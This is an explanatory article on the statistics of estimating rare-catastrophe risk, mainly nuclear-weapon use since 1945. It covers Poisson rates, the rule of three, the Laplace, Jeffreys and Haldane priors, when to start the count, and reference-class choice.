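# Estimating the risk of unprecedented catastrophes from a few past disasters

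## Why is the risk of a rare catastrophe hard to estimate from history?

Catastrophes that would kill a large share of humanity or do comparable harm have happened rarely or never. Examples include a nuclear war between great powers, a pandemic far deadlier than any on record, and a disaster caused by artificial intelligence. Insurers can estimate the risk of house fires because thousands of houses burn every year, but researchers estimating the risk of these catastrophes have only a handful of past disasters to work from, most of them much smaller, and long periods without a disaster.

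Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki three days later. Yamaguchi (2026), in *Nagasaki marks 81st atomic bomb anniversary*, puts the dead at 140,000 in Hiroshima and, by the end of that year, 70,000 in Nagasaki. The Nagasaki bombing remains the last use of a nuclear weapon in conflict (Morning Star, *This Hiroshima Day, we are closer than ever to nuclear war*, 2026). Eighty-one years without another rule out some estimates of how likely a state is to use one in war during the next year, but leave a very wide range. Such use would also not necessarily be a catastrophe. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* points out that some nuclear wars, perhaps involving only a few high-altitude explosions, would fall well short of one.

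### Frequency, rate and exposure

Dividing events by years gives a poor estimate of risk when the record contains no events. Zero uses in 81 years gives an observed frequency of zero, but hardly anyone believes that the chance for next year is zero. Engineers have the same problem with less serious events. *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026) deals with power sources that suddenly disconnect from the electricity grid. Some wind farms had no disconnections in four years of observation, so simple division gave them a rate of zero and they dropped out of the risk calculation, whatever their size. The paper calls that outcome physically unreasonable.

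The aim is to estimate the underlying rate, which is the average number of events per year that present conditions would produce if they lasted indefinitely. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives the example of a power plant that loses its outside electricity supply at a rate of 0.05 a year. The losses come twenty years apart on average, but not at regular intervals. At a rate of one in 10,000 a year, the average gap is 10,000 years, and no plant will run long enough for anyone to observe it. The rate is still useful for calculating the chance of an event over any given period.

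A rate also needs a denominator, called exposure, which is the amount of time or activity during which the event could have happened. For example, a hundred reactors running for ten years give 1,000 reactor-years of exposure. For nuclear war the natural unit is the calendar year, but someone who thinks the danger lies mostly in confrontations between nuclear powers might count crises instead, and would get a different denominator from the same history.

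The simplest model that connects a rate to a record is the Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a constant rate, like calls reaching a switchboard on a steady afternoon. Siu and colleagues list its assumptions. The process that produces the events does not change over time, an event in one period does not alter the chance of an event in another, and two events practically never fall at the same instant. If λ is the rate per year, it follows that

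P(exactly R events in t years) = (λt)^R / R! × e^(−λt)

and, setting R to zero,

P(no event in t years) = e^(−λt).

The chance of at least one event is then 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when that product is small. Putting 81 years into the formula shows how little a quiet record settles. (The clock starts just after Nagasaki, which is itself a choice.)

| Assumed rate per year | Chance of 81 quiet years | Chance of at least one event in the next year | Chance of at least one event in the next 100 years |
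|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 92% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 44% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 50 | 20% | 2% | 86% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.03% | 10% | over 99.9% |

The 81 years since 1945 without a nuclear war are enough to reject a constant annual risk of one in ten, but not one in fifty. At one in fifty, the chance of getting through 81 years without a war is about one in five. Any annual risk from one in fifty down to one in 10,000 would mean the record since 1945 took at most moderate luck. The highest risk in that range is two hundred times the lowest, and the difference matters enormously for policy. Even the lower risks deserve attention over long periods, as Bunn (2026) points out in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* about an annual chance of one in a thousand.

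### Chance variation and ignorance of the rate

That table involves two kinds of uncertainty. The first, which risk analysts call aleatory uncertainty, is chance variation. Even someone who knew the rate exactly would not know whether an event would occur next year. The second, epistemic uncertainty, exists because nobody knows the rate exactly. Siu and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a pump. The number of times it fails in a series of trials is a matter of chance, but its underlying failure rate is fixed and unknown, and more trials narrow the range of plausible values.

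Engineers can run more trials to learn how often a pump fails, but evidence about the risk of nuclear war accumulates only one year at a time. If another 81 years pass without nuclear war, an estimator in 2107 could fairly confidently reject a constant annual risk of one in 50, which would produce 162 quiet years in a row only 4% of the time. They would still have almost no grounds for choosing between an annual risk of one in 1,000 and one in 10,000.

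A sensible forecast has to account for both kinds of uncertainty. *Comparing classical and Bayesian methods for predicting hurricane landfall rates* describes how a forecaster can do this by taking a weighted average over all the rates that could have produced the past record, instead of picking the single rate that fits it best. Averaging is especially important for an event with no past occurrences, because the single best-fitting rate is exactly zero.

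The weights come from Bayes' theorem, and the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked through a small example in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). An urn holds two balls, each white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, draws again, and gets white both times, so the urn holds either two white balls or one of each. The prior is the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence, and Laplace in effect started with one half for each. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true. Two white draws are certain from the all-white urn and have a one-quarter chance from the mixed one. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood and rescaling the results to add up to one gives the posterior, the probability after the evidence, which is four fifths for the all-white urn and one fifth for the mixed one. The chance that a third draw will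 be white is therefore nine tenths.

If someone had instead filled the urn by tossing a coin for each ball, a mixed urn would have been twice as likely at the outset as an all-white one, and the same two draws would give 5/6. A few hundred more draws would nearly erase the difference between the two answers, but we don't have that many observations of rare events. *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024) states that if an event's true probability is around one in n or smaller, the prior can still strongly influence the result after n observations. This problem also affects priors designed to express ignorance. Siu and colleagues tried three of them on a type of severe radioactive release that no US reactor had ever had, and warned that the evidence was so weak that the choice of prior mattered.

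Eighty-one years without a nuclear catastrophe are about 4.7 times as probable if the annual risk is one in 1,000 as if it is one in 50. Someone who initially thought the higher risk was ten times as likely as the lower one should still think it about twice as likely after considering this record. Between annual risks of one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, the record shifts the odds by only 8%.

### Whether to give a number at all

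Some specialists conclude that one should not try to estimate the risk of a rare catastrophe. In autumn 2022, during Russia's war on Ukraine, commentators published odds of nuclear use from 10% to 25%. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* recounts the argument that followed. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, held that nuclear strikes are too rare for anyone to calculate their frequency, and that turning such a frequency into a probability is meaningless. Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, replied that this is an objection to methods that rely on a sample of similar past events, and that one can still start with a subjective probability and revise it as information arrives.

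The Brookings commentary agrees that the sample is too small, but it also rejects subjective estimates because nobody can tell which is right. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and one in two, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at one in a hundred. Nor does anyone have the usual kind of expertise, which comes from experience. As the economist Alain Enthoven told an Air Force general, "I've fought just as many nuclear wars as you have."

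That objection is mostly right about precision, but it overstates how hard it is to use history to choose between estimates. The peaceful end of the 1962 crisis favours Bundy's figure over Kennedy's, but only by a factor of between one and a half and two, which is too little to change a firm opinion. A long record without nuclear war is stronger evidence, at least against the highest estimates, and all but rules out a constant risk of one in ten per year. Declining to estimate is also a problem, because a government deciding how much to spend on preventing a war acts on some estimate, whether or not an official has written it down. Spencer Graves, a statistician whose own figures for nuclear war were criticised as rank speculation, replied that refusing to speculate is "behaviorally equivalent" to calling the probability negligible. Still, none of this justifies a figure as precise as the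 16.8% that one commentator offered in 2022.

### Where the inquiry came from

The problem was first treated mathematically about two centuries ago. Laplace derived a rule that if an event has occurred n times without fail, the chance that it will occur again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). He applied it to five thousand years of sunrises, but added that anyone who understood the mechanism behind days and seasons should be far more confident than the rule allowed. In the 1940s the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson applied statistics to war. According to *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), he argued that the wars of 1820 to 1945 began like events in a Poisson process and that their sizes followed a power law, a distribution in which a few enormous events account for much of the total. His ideas became widely known only after two posthumous books in 1960, according to American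 Scientist's *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels*. Nuclear engineers had to estimate the probability of what NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* describes as "an accident that had never happened before". Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, reports that estimates from the mid-1960s ranged from one major accident in 500 years of operation to one in 10^16. The Reactor Safety Study, published in 1975, tried to improve on them by calculating the overall risk from the failures of individual components, Wellock reports. Since about 2000, researchers in the field of global catastrophic risk, including Baum's institute, have applied such methods to threats to humanity as a whole.

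### What the simple model leaves out

The difficulty so far comes from having too few events, even when the model is correct. Real histories also depart from the model in several ways, and more years of data would not fix all of the resulting problems.

Counting cases together requires assuming that they are similar enough that their order and identity do not affect the estimate, which statisticians call exchangeability. Siu and colleagues object to accident rates that other researchers have computed from the world's reactors, because the calculation treats every plant as identical in design and operation. The assumption is even more doubtful for Hiroshima and Nagasaki, since in 1945 only one country had the bomb and its enemy could not reply in kind. The number of past cases is two if each attack counts as an example of the catastrophe feared in 2027, one if the war counts as a single case,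 and zero if the attacks are too different to count.

The largest event on record is a poor guide to the largest possible event. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest terrorist event (Clauset and Woodard, 2013, *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*). Because large events are rare, estimates of their probability fluctuate most in the range where accuracy is most needed, and assuming the wrong shape for that part of the distribution can lead to severe underestimates. The gap between the largest recorded event and the largest possible one is even wider for nuclear war, because only two nuclear bombs have been used in war and many of today's weapons are roughly ten times as destructive.

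The timing of past disasters is also misleading, because independent events that occur at a constant rate tend to form clusters with occasional long lulls. In a Poisson process, about 63% of the gaps between events are shorter than the average gap. If the rate is known, a quiet decade doesn't change the chance of an event in the next decade. If the rate is unknown, a quiet decade should lower the estimate a little, because it is slightly more likely under a low rate than a high one. A long peace should therefore make war seem slightly less likely, unless there is a separate reason to think that conditions have worsened.

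Some of the relevant evidence is also secret. According to the Brookings commentary, nuclear threats are public while much of the effort to defuse them is private, so outsiders tend to raise their estimates of the risk with every repeated threat. Secrecy can also lead outsiders to underestimate the risk, since a government may never disclose how close an accident or false alarm came to disaster. In the extreme case, a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no one to record it, so any species that looks back at its own history will find that it has never gone extinct.

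Finally, the rate itself changes over time. Bunn notes that there are now nine nuclear-armed states, the last treaty limiting US and Russian forces expired in February 2026, China's nuclear force has more than tripled, and militaries have built AI deeply into their operations, with effects on crises that he says we mostly do not understand. How much we can infer about the risk in 2027 from the quiet years of the 1970s depends on a judgement about which of these changes matter, and counting quiet years cannot supply that judgement. A new event would not fully settle the question either. Siu and colleagues remark that after a major accident the analyst must at least re-examine the Poisson model, because the accident may prompt changes that invalidate the assumption of a constant rate.

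## What can be concluded from zero, one or a few recorded events?

If we assume that the risk has been constant, the problem is purely statistical. How much can we infer from a record of zero, one or three events?

The example is again the 81 years since Nagasaki, and an event means any use of a nuclear weapon in war, even a single strike.

### The rule of three

Suppose an event has the same chance p in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never occurs is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The rule of three comes from finding the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

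(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and the upper bound on p is about 3/n. Painsky (2022) derives this bound by the same steps in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*.

If each year counts as one trial, the bound for nuclear use is 3/81, or 3.7% a year (3.6% without the approximation). If the annual risk were any higher, the chance of 81 years without nuclear use would be less than 5%. The bound falls slowly as such years accumulate, and it never reaches zero. By a formula in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (Chang, 2026), it would take 299 such years in total to bring the bound below 1% and about 3,000 to bring it below one in 1,000. More generally, Chang argues that a finite run of non-events can support the claim that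 a probability is below some threshold, but not that it is exactly zero.

The rule is best known in medicine. It first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and drug regulators require it for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for X-rays. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the first 167 patients to get the new one had none. The rule of three puts the new risk at no more than 1.8%, so the new agent could be anywhere from completely safe to twelve times as dangerous as the old one.

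Using the upper bound as a cautious estimate can mislead, as Winkler and colleagues explain. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gave an upper bound of 3/13,000 for the test's false-positive rate. Putting that bound into Bayes' theorem gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, whereas putting in the observed rate of zero made it certain that she had it. The three statisticians' own estimate, which drew on what medical experts knew about the test, was 5.3%, so the supposedly cautious bound had understated her chance of having the disorder.

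Projecting a 3.7% annual chance of nuclear use into the future would be the equivalent mistake. It implies a chance above 97% that nuclear weapons will be used within 100 years, but 3.7% is only the highest annual chance that the record does not rule out.

The bound also assumes that the estimator chose one kind of event in advance. Someone who lists catastrophes that have never happened is testing many kinds at once, and the more kinds there are, the more likely it is that at least one has a high rate and has been absent only by chance. Painsky describes a standard correction, which replaces 3/n with ln(k/0.05)/n for k kinds of event. With ten kinds, each absent for 81 years, the limit on each rises from 3.7% to 6.5% a year. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, found tighter corrections,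 but proved that some correction for the number of unseen kinds is unavoidable.

### Three estimates from the same 81 years

A government planning for nuclear war needs an estimate of the risk as well as an upper limit on it, and the estimate requires a prior. In *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, Semkow (2023) found no acceptable way to handle a count of zero within classical statistics, which does not use priors.

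Laplace's rule of succession starts by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n trials with no event, Bayes' theorem weights each value by its likelihood, (1 − p)^n, and the weighted average of p is 1/(n + 2). With S events in n trials, the estimate is (S + 1)/(n + 2), which is the event frequency after adding two imaginary trials to the record, one with an event and one without. For nuclear use, the rule gives a probability of 1 in 83, or 1.2%, for the next year.

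The Jeffreys version, named after the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, initially gives more weight to values of p near 0 and 1. Its prior density is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)). The estimate becomes (S + ½)/(n + 1), which is equivalent to adding one imaginary year containing half an event. This gives 0.5/82, about 0.6%, or 1 in 164.

In 1932 the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane took a different approach, which allowed for the possibility that an event never happens at all. Laplace's rule excludes that possibility from the start, however long the clean record, because a prior spread smoothly over all values of p gives no weight to the single value zero. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, illustrate this problem with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. By 2014 mathematicians had checked about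 2 × 10^18 cases without finding an exception. Laplace's rule would still give only an even chance that another batch of about the same size contained no exception, though few mathematicians would have bet on finding one at those odds.

Haldane's remedy was to give "this never happens" a prior probability of one half and to spread the other half evenly, as Laplace did. The calculation for nuclear use then has three steps:

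1. If nuclear use never happens, 81 quiet years are certain. If it can happen, and every annual probability is equally likely, the chance of 81 quiet years is 1/(n + 1), or 1/82.
2. The record therefore favours "never" by 82 to 1. As the two hypotheses started level, "never" now has a probability of 82/83, and "it can happen" has 1/83.
3. If it can happen, the chance for next year is Laplace's 1/83. The overall chance is 1/83 × 1/83, or 1 in 6,889.

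Laplace's estimate is about twice Jeffreys' and 83 times Haldane's. All three use the same record and likelihood and differ only in the prior.

| Rule | Prior | Chance of nuclear use in the next year | Chance in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | All annual probabilities equally likely | 1 in 83 (1.2%) | 55% |
| Jeffreys | Extra weight near 0 and near 1 | 1 in 164 (0.6%) | 33% |
| Haldane | Half on "never", half spread as in Laplace | 1 in 6,889 (0.015%) | 0.7% |

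Under Laplace's rule, each further quiet year lowers the estimated risk for the year after it. The chance of another 100 quiet years is therefore 82/83 × 83/84 × … × 181/182, which cancels to 82/182, or 45%. That leaves a 55% chance of at least one use. Compounding 1/83 over 100 years, as if it were a known rate, would give 70%.

### Which of these priors is reasonable?

Laplace's and Jeffreys' priors are both meant to express ignorance, but they differ because a prior that is flat on one scale is not flat on another. *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) shows that Laplace's prior is flat in the probability itself, while Jeffreys' is flat in an arcsine transformation of it. Another prior, flat in the logarithm of the odds, gives no usable answer when no events have been recorded. It is called the Haldane prior but is unrelated to the rule above.

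Statisticians have not agreed on which prior to use. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, favour Laplace's flat prior. Maxwell (2011), in *Chi-square Intervals for a Poisson Parameter*, checked how often 95% intervals based on each prior would contain the true value, for expected counts from 0.1 to 75. Both averaged 95%, but in the worst case Laplace's intervals contained the true value only 82% of the time and Jeffreys' 90%, which is a modest argument for Jeffreys' prior. Their estimates differ only by a factor of two, which is small compared with the other uncertainties about nuclear war.

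Haldane's rule is harder to defend for this purpose. Its prior makes sense for a mathematical conjecture or a proposed law of nature, where "no exceptions, ever" is a serious hypothesis. Nuclear weapons have already destroyed two cities, and nine states have them. "Never" could mean here that deterrence has made their use impossible, and giving that a probability of one half is a strong opinion about politics. Lowering that probability to one in ten raises the estimate to about 1 in 840 for the next year and 5% for the next 100 years. With one in a hundred, the estimates are close to those from Jeffreys' rule. Jeffreys proposed a very similar prior a year after Haldane, and *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020) describes its construction as ingenious but ad hoc.

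Haldane's low figure also depends on the alternative he compares with "never". That alternative spreads its weight evenly over all annual risks, including 50% and 90%, which 81 quiet years easily rule out, so the record favours "never" by 82 to 1. Against a fixed annual risk of one in 1,000, the record favours "never" by only 8%. Wagenmakers and colleagues give a formula for milder alternatives. If the alternative is a spread of risks averaging about 1% a year, and "never" still starts with a probability of one half, the estimated risk is about 1 in 510 for next year and 13% for the next 100 years. The estimate for next year is more than thirteen times higher than under Haldane's alternative because the milder one remains plausible after 81 quiet years.

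The choice of time unit causes a related problem. Sevilla and Erdil's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (2022) gives the example of two seismologists, Ada and Byron, whose region has had no earthquakes for ten years. Ada treats the decade as one trial and gets a one-in-three chance of an earthquake in the next decade. Byron treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 10 in 21, about 48%, for the same forecast. Dividing the decade more finely brings the answer closer to one half. Ada and Byron unknowingly started from different priors, because assuming ignorance about the chance per decade is different from assuming ignorance about the chance per year.

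Sevilla and Erdil's solution is to work in continuous time. If T years have passed with no event, the chance of no event in the next t years is

(1 + t/T)^(−1).

For nuclear use this gives 1 in 82 for next year and 55% for the next 100 years, practically the same as Laplace's rule with yearly trials. With Haldane's rule, by contrast, counting the same 81 years as about 29,600 days lowers the estimate for the next 100 years from 0.7% to about 0.002%. This happens because the alternative to "never" now includes the possibility that a nuclear strike is more likely than not on any given day, so the record counts even more heavily against that alternative. An estimate that depends this much on the unit of time should not guide policy.

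### What one event or a few would add

Once an event has occurred, the record sets a lower limit on the rate as well as an upper one. The usual method is to find limits on the expected count, which is the average number of events that the true rate would produce over the period. For a single event, the lower limit is 0.03, the expected count at which the chance of one or more events is only 2.5%. The upper limit is 5.6, at which the chance of one or fewer events is only 2.5%. Over 81 years, those limits correspond to annual rates of about 1 in 3,200 and 1 in 15.

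The table gives these intervals for small counts, taken from McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution*. The figure for 30 events comes from McGill University.

| Events observed | 95% interval for the expected count | Upper limit divided by lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | no lower limit |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 220 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 | 30 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 14 |
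| 6 | 2.2 to 13.1 | 6 |
| 30 | 20.2 to 42.8 | 2 |

(With zero events the upper limit is 3.7 expected events where the rule of three has 3.0, because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% at the upper end. Over 81 years it works out at 4.6% a year.)

The first few events reduce the relative uncertainty a good deal, mainly by raising the lower limit, but later events reduce it more slowly. With three events, the highest plausible rate is still fourteen times the lowest, and even with thirty it is twice the lowest. Halving the relative uncertainty takes roughly four times as many events. These intervals contain the true value more than 95% of the time, so they are slightly wider than necessary, but the shorter ones that Maxwell examined lead to much the same conclusions.

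A single event would also bring the priors' estimates much closer together. If some state used a nuclear weapon next year, Laplace's estimate for the following year would rise from 1 in 83 to 1 in 42, and Jeffreys' from 1 in 164 to 1 in 55. Haldane's would rise from 1 in 6,889 to 1 in 42, because one use would rule out the hypothesis that a state never uses one and leave only Laplace's prior. Haldane's estimate could grow more than 160-fold after one observation because it mostly reflects confidence in that hypothesis, and a forecaster who quotes it should say so.

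Sevilla and Erdil use earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in Chile to show that the prior has less influence as more events are included. In 2022, they estimated the chance of another such earthquake before 2030. With only the three most recent earthquakes, their preferred prior gave 62% and Laplace's rule with monthly trials gave 76%. With the fourteen most recent, going back to 1906, their preferred prior gave 56% and Laplace's rule with yearly trials gave 60%.

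### When to start the clock

The 81 years of nuclear exposure begin just after Nagasaki. Someone who thinks the danger comes from confrontation between two nuclear powers might instead begin with the first Soviet test in 1949, and someone who thinks the Cuban missile crisis changed how leaders behave might begin in 1962. Others would start with the end of the Soviet Union in 1991.

| Exposure begins | Quiet years | Upper bound from the rule of three | Laplace's estimate for next year |
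|---|---|---|---|
| After Nagasaki, 1945 | 81 | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| First Soviet test, 1949 | 77 | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| After the Cuban crisis, 1962 | 64 | 4.7% | 1.5% |
| End of the Soviet Union, 1991 | 35 | 8.6% | 2.7% |

Moving the start from 1945 to 1991 more than doubles both figures, even though nobody used a nuclear weapon in the years left out. The figures rise only because an analyst who thinks the old record is irrelevant has less evidence of safety. Someone could even argue that everything changed in February 2026, when the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear forces expired. With no full year on record, the rule of three sets no limit, and Laplace's rule gives a one-in-two chance of nuclear use in the next year. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule and Laplace's both do badly in such cases, when the period of observation is short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait.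 The warning matters for any new technology, including AI.

The count can also start slightly earlier, with the first nuclear test in July 1945, three weeks before Hiroshima. If the two bombings count as one event because they belong to one war, the record then contains one event in 81 years. Sevilla and Erdil's formula for the chance of no event in the next t years, after S events in a fixed period of T years, is (1 + t/T)^(−(S+1)). The chance of an event is therefore 2.4% for next year and 80% for the next 100 years, compared with 1.2% and 55% if the record contained no event.

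Three weeks of extra exposure cannot justify such a difference on their own. The right count depends on why the analyst chose the starting date. If the record begins with Hiroshima because it was the first use, the record was certain to open with an event whatever the true rate, so that event is not evidence about the rate and the analyst should leave it out. If the analyst would have started the record in July 1945 regardless of what followed, the bombings are evidence and belong in the count.

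The same issue arises with older disasters. Sevilla and Erdil mention pandemics that killed more than 3% of the world's population. Wikipedia lists three, starting with the Antonine Plague in AD 165. The list starts then because that plague was bad enough for people to remember, not because anyone began recording pandemics that year. Sevilla and Erdil's formulas give about a 15% chance of another such pandemic in the next 100 years if we leave the Antonine Plague out of the count, and 19% if we include it.

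An event that ends the record because it prompted the study needs different treatment. If an analyst had decided long ago to watch for one particular kind of disaster and to publish an estimate when the first one occurred, the length of the wait would be informative and the event should count. The way the record ended still affects classical intervals. With one event in 81 years, the upper limit on the annual rate is 4.6% if the plan was to stop at the first event, and 6.9% if the plan was to watch for 81 years. Bayesian estimates are the same under both plans, because the likelihood depends on the rate in the same way.

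In practice, few people plan so far ahead. Researchers tend to study a kind of disaster because one has just happened, and that does bias the count. Imagine a hundred kinds of disaster, each with a true rate of one in 1,000 a year. One of them will strike about every ten years. A researcher who then looks at the past 81 years of that kind of disaster will always find at least one event, and will estimate the rate at 1 in 81 a year or higher, at least twelve times the true rate. The calculation should also include the ninety-nine kinds that did not happen, but no one was prompted to study them.

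### Whether the priors are arbitrary

Critics say these rules turn an arbitrary assumption into a precise-looking number. People who admired the method have long made this complaint too. Augustus De Morgan, who promoted Laplace's work in England, wrote in 1847 that such probabilities were only minimum values, which other knowledge could raise. Jeffreys wrote that Laplace's rule "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's."

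Before the record is considered, Laplace's prior gives even odds that the annual risk of nuclear war is above 50%, and it is hard to imagine anyone who believes that. Laplace's rule also gives a 1 in 83 chance in the next year to anything that has not happened in 81 years, whether a nuclear strike or an invasion from Mars. Winkler and colleagues conclude that when different ways of expressing ignorance produce very different answers, none of the answers can be called objective. They recommend a prior that reflects what the estimator knows. For the new contrast agent, they built one around the known risk of the old agent and estimated a risk of 0.022%, with an upper limit of 0.11%, far below the 1.8% from the rule of three.

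Choosing a prior from real knowledge is harder for nuclear war, which has no older version with a known risk. An estimator can instead try a range of priors that informed people might hold and see which conclusions hold under all of them. Suppose three people start with opinions equivalent, under Laplace's rule, to one event in 10 years, one in 100 and one in 1,000. Adding 81 years without a nuclear war to each gives annual probabilities of 1 in 91, 1 in 181 and 1 in 1,081. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates shrinks from a factor of 100 to about 12, almost entirely because the highest falls from 10% to 1.1%, while the lowest barely changes from 0.1%.

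High annual rates now look unlikely under almost any prior, so that conclusion is not arbitrary. Even someone who began by thinking an annual risk of 10% was a hundred times as likely as one of 1% should now think 1% more than twenty times as likely as 10%. To still believe in a constant 10%, a person would need to have been nearly certain of it in 1945, or to have some reason to discount most of the years since.

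The objection still holds for rates of one in 1,000 and below, because the years without an event barely favour one such rate over another. Any disagreement about rates this low has to be based on other evidence, such as how close past crises came to nuclear use.

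## Which past events should be counted, and which are missing from the record?

Every estimate from zero or a few events begins with a count. The analyst has to decide which past events are similar enough to the feared one to include, and check whether any are missing from the record. Either step can change the estimate more than the choice between Laplace's rule and Jeffreys' does.

### One case, several base rates

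A base rate is the frequency of an event in a chosen set of past cases, called the reference class. Any case belongs to many such sets, and they rarely give the same frequency. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, illustrate this with a version of an old legal puzzle. A thousand people attend a rodeo, but only ten have paid. Nine of the ten former Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is a Canadian former Boy Scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% based on everyone at the rodeo, 10% based on the scouts, and 33% based on the Canadians. Nobody else there is both Canadian and a former scout, so the data don't determine which figure to use.

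Ordinary forecasts also depend on which past events are counted. In *Base Rates and Reference Classes*, a lecture for a forecasting course, Jacob Steinhardt (2024) asks how likely it was, as of January 2022, that Joe Biden would still be president on 1 November 2024. Of all past presidential terms, 84% had run the full four years. Among presidents who had already lasted 288 days, 92% finished the term. Counting only this second group halves the estimated chance of an early end, from 16% to 8%.

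The problem is less serious when we have many predictions to make. Roth and Tolbert consider two models that predict which hospital patients will be readmitted. If both fit the existing data but disagree about a large group of patients, the outcomes for that group will show that at least one model is wrong, and the hospital can correct it. Someone estimating the chance of nuclear war in 2027 will see only one outcome, which will probably be compatible with all the available estimates.

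### When past cases can be pooled

The usual justification for pooling cases is exchangeability, which means that reordering the outcomes would not change their probability. Tosses of the same coin are normally exchangeable. *On the de Finetti's representation theorem* (Serafino, 2016) gives the

 example of a footballer practising penalties, whose kicks are not exchangeable because the player improves with practice, making three misses followed by two goals more likely than two goals followed by three misses.

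The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1930 why this matters. If an indefinitely long series of yes-or-no outcomes is exchangeable, the probability of any particular sequence with k events in n trials must take the form

P = ∫ θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k) π(θ) dθ, with θ running from 0 to 1.

This is what we would get if every trial had the same unknown chance θ, and π(θ) were a prior over its possible values. A flat π gives Laplace's rule. If we accept exchangeability, we can therefore treat the past as evidence about a single underlying chance. Otherwise, we need some other reason to think the past frequency applies to next year.

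Exchangeability means that, in the 81 years since Nagasaki, a single nuclear strike would have been as likely in 1950 as in 1985 or 2020. That is hard to believe, because missiles have cut the warning time before an attack from hours to minutes, and safeguards such as the hotline between Washington and Moscow did not exist before 1963. Population growth matters more for epidemics, since a new disease now has more people to infect and faster transport between them. Metaculus' *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* makes a similar point with an invented figure. If North Korea had tested an intercontinental missile in 5% of the past fifty years, 5% might be a sensible starting point for next year, but politics drives the tests, so the true chance need not be 5%.

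History is still useful despite changes of this kind. An analyst can sometimes adjust for population by counting deaths per head. An analyst can also treat years as exchangeable only within a period when conditions were similar, but this leaves fewer years to work with.

### A narrow class or a broad one?

*A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision* (Wallmann, 2017) describes the resulting trade-off. Suppose 27.3% of Austrian men smoke, but 35.7% of those aged 32 do. For Roland, a 32-year-old Austrian man, the second figure is better because it uses more of what we know about him. But narrow classes have few members, and from a small sample we might learn only that between 20% and 50% of men his age smoke. The Victorian logician John Venn, who noticed this conflict, thought the reason for ignoring very narrow classes was practical rather than theoretical.

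When a broad class gives a precise figure and a narrower class gives only a range, one proposed rule uses the precise figure if it falls within that range. Wallmann uses another philosopher's example to show why this goes wrong. A company orders 51% red balls for its urns overall, and its Taiwan division orders between 1% and 52% red. The rule gives a 51% chance of drawing red from a Taiwanese urn, which implies that a gambler should bet on red, even though almost all of Taiwan's range is below 50%.

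Wallmann's alternative is a Bayesian analysis in which the sample from the narrow class updates a prior, so the estimate draws on both classes. For illustration, suppose we treat the national figure of 27.3% as worth twenty observations. If five out of ten 32-year-olds in a sample smoke, the combined estimate is (5.46 + 5)/30, or 35%. If 500 out of 1,000 smoke, it is almost 50%, because the larger sample outweighs the national figure. The number of observations the national figure is worth depends on how much smoking varies between age groups, which the analyst also has to estimate.

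For nuclear war, a narrow reference class might be armed clashes between two nuclear powers, such as the Soviet–Chinese border fighting of 1969 or the Kargil war between India and Pakistan in 1999. There have been too few of these to estimate a rate precisely. Wars between great powers since 1500 are more numerous, but most of the governments that fought them had no reason to fear annihilation.

### A count of historical catastrophes

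In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt (2023) counted a very broad class of events: all those that killed a large share of humanity. Steinhardt took the data from Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and divided each death toll by the world's population when the event began. Steinhardt excluded genocides because war death tolls often include them already, and technological disasters because they had killed far fewer people.

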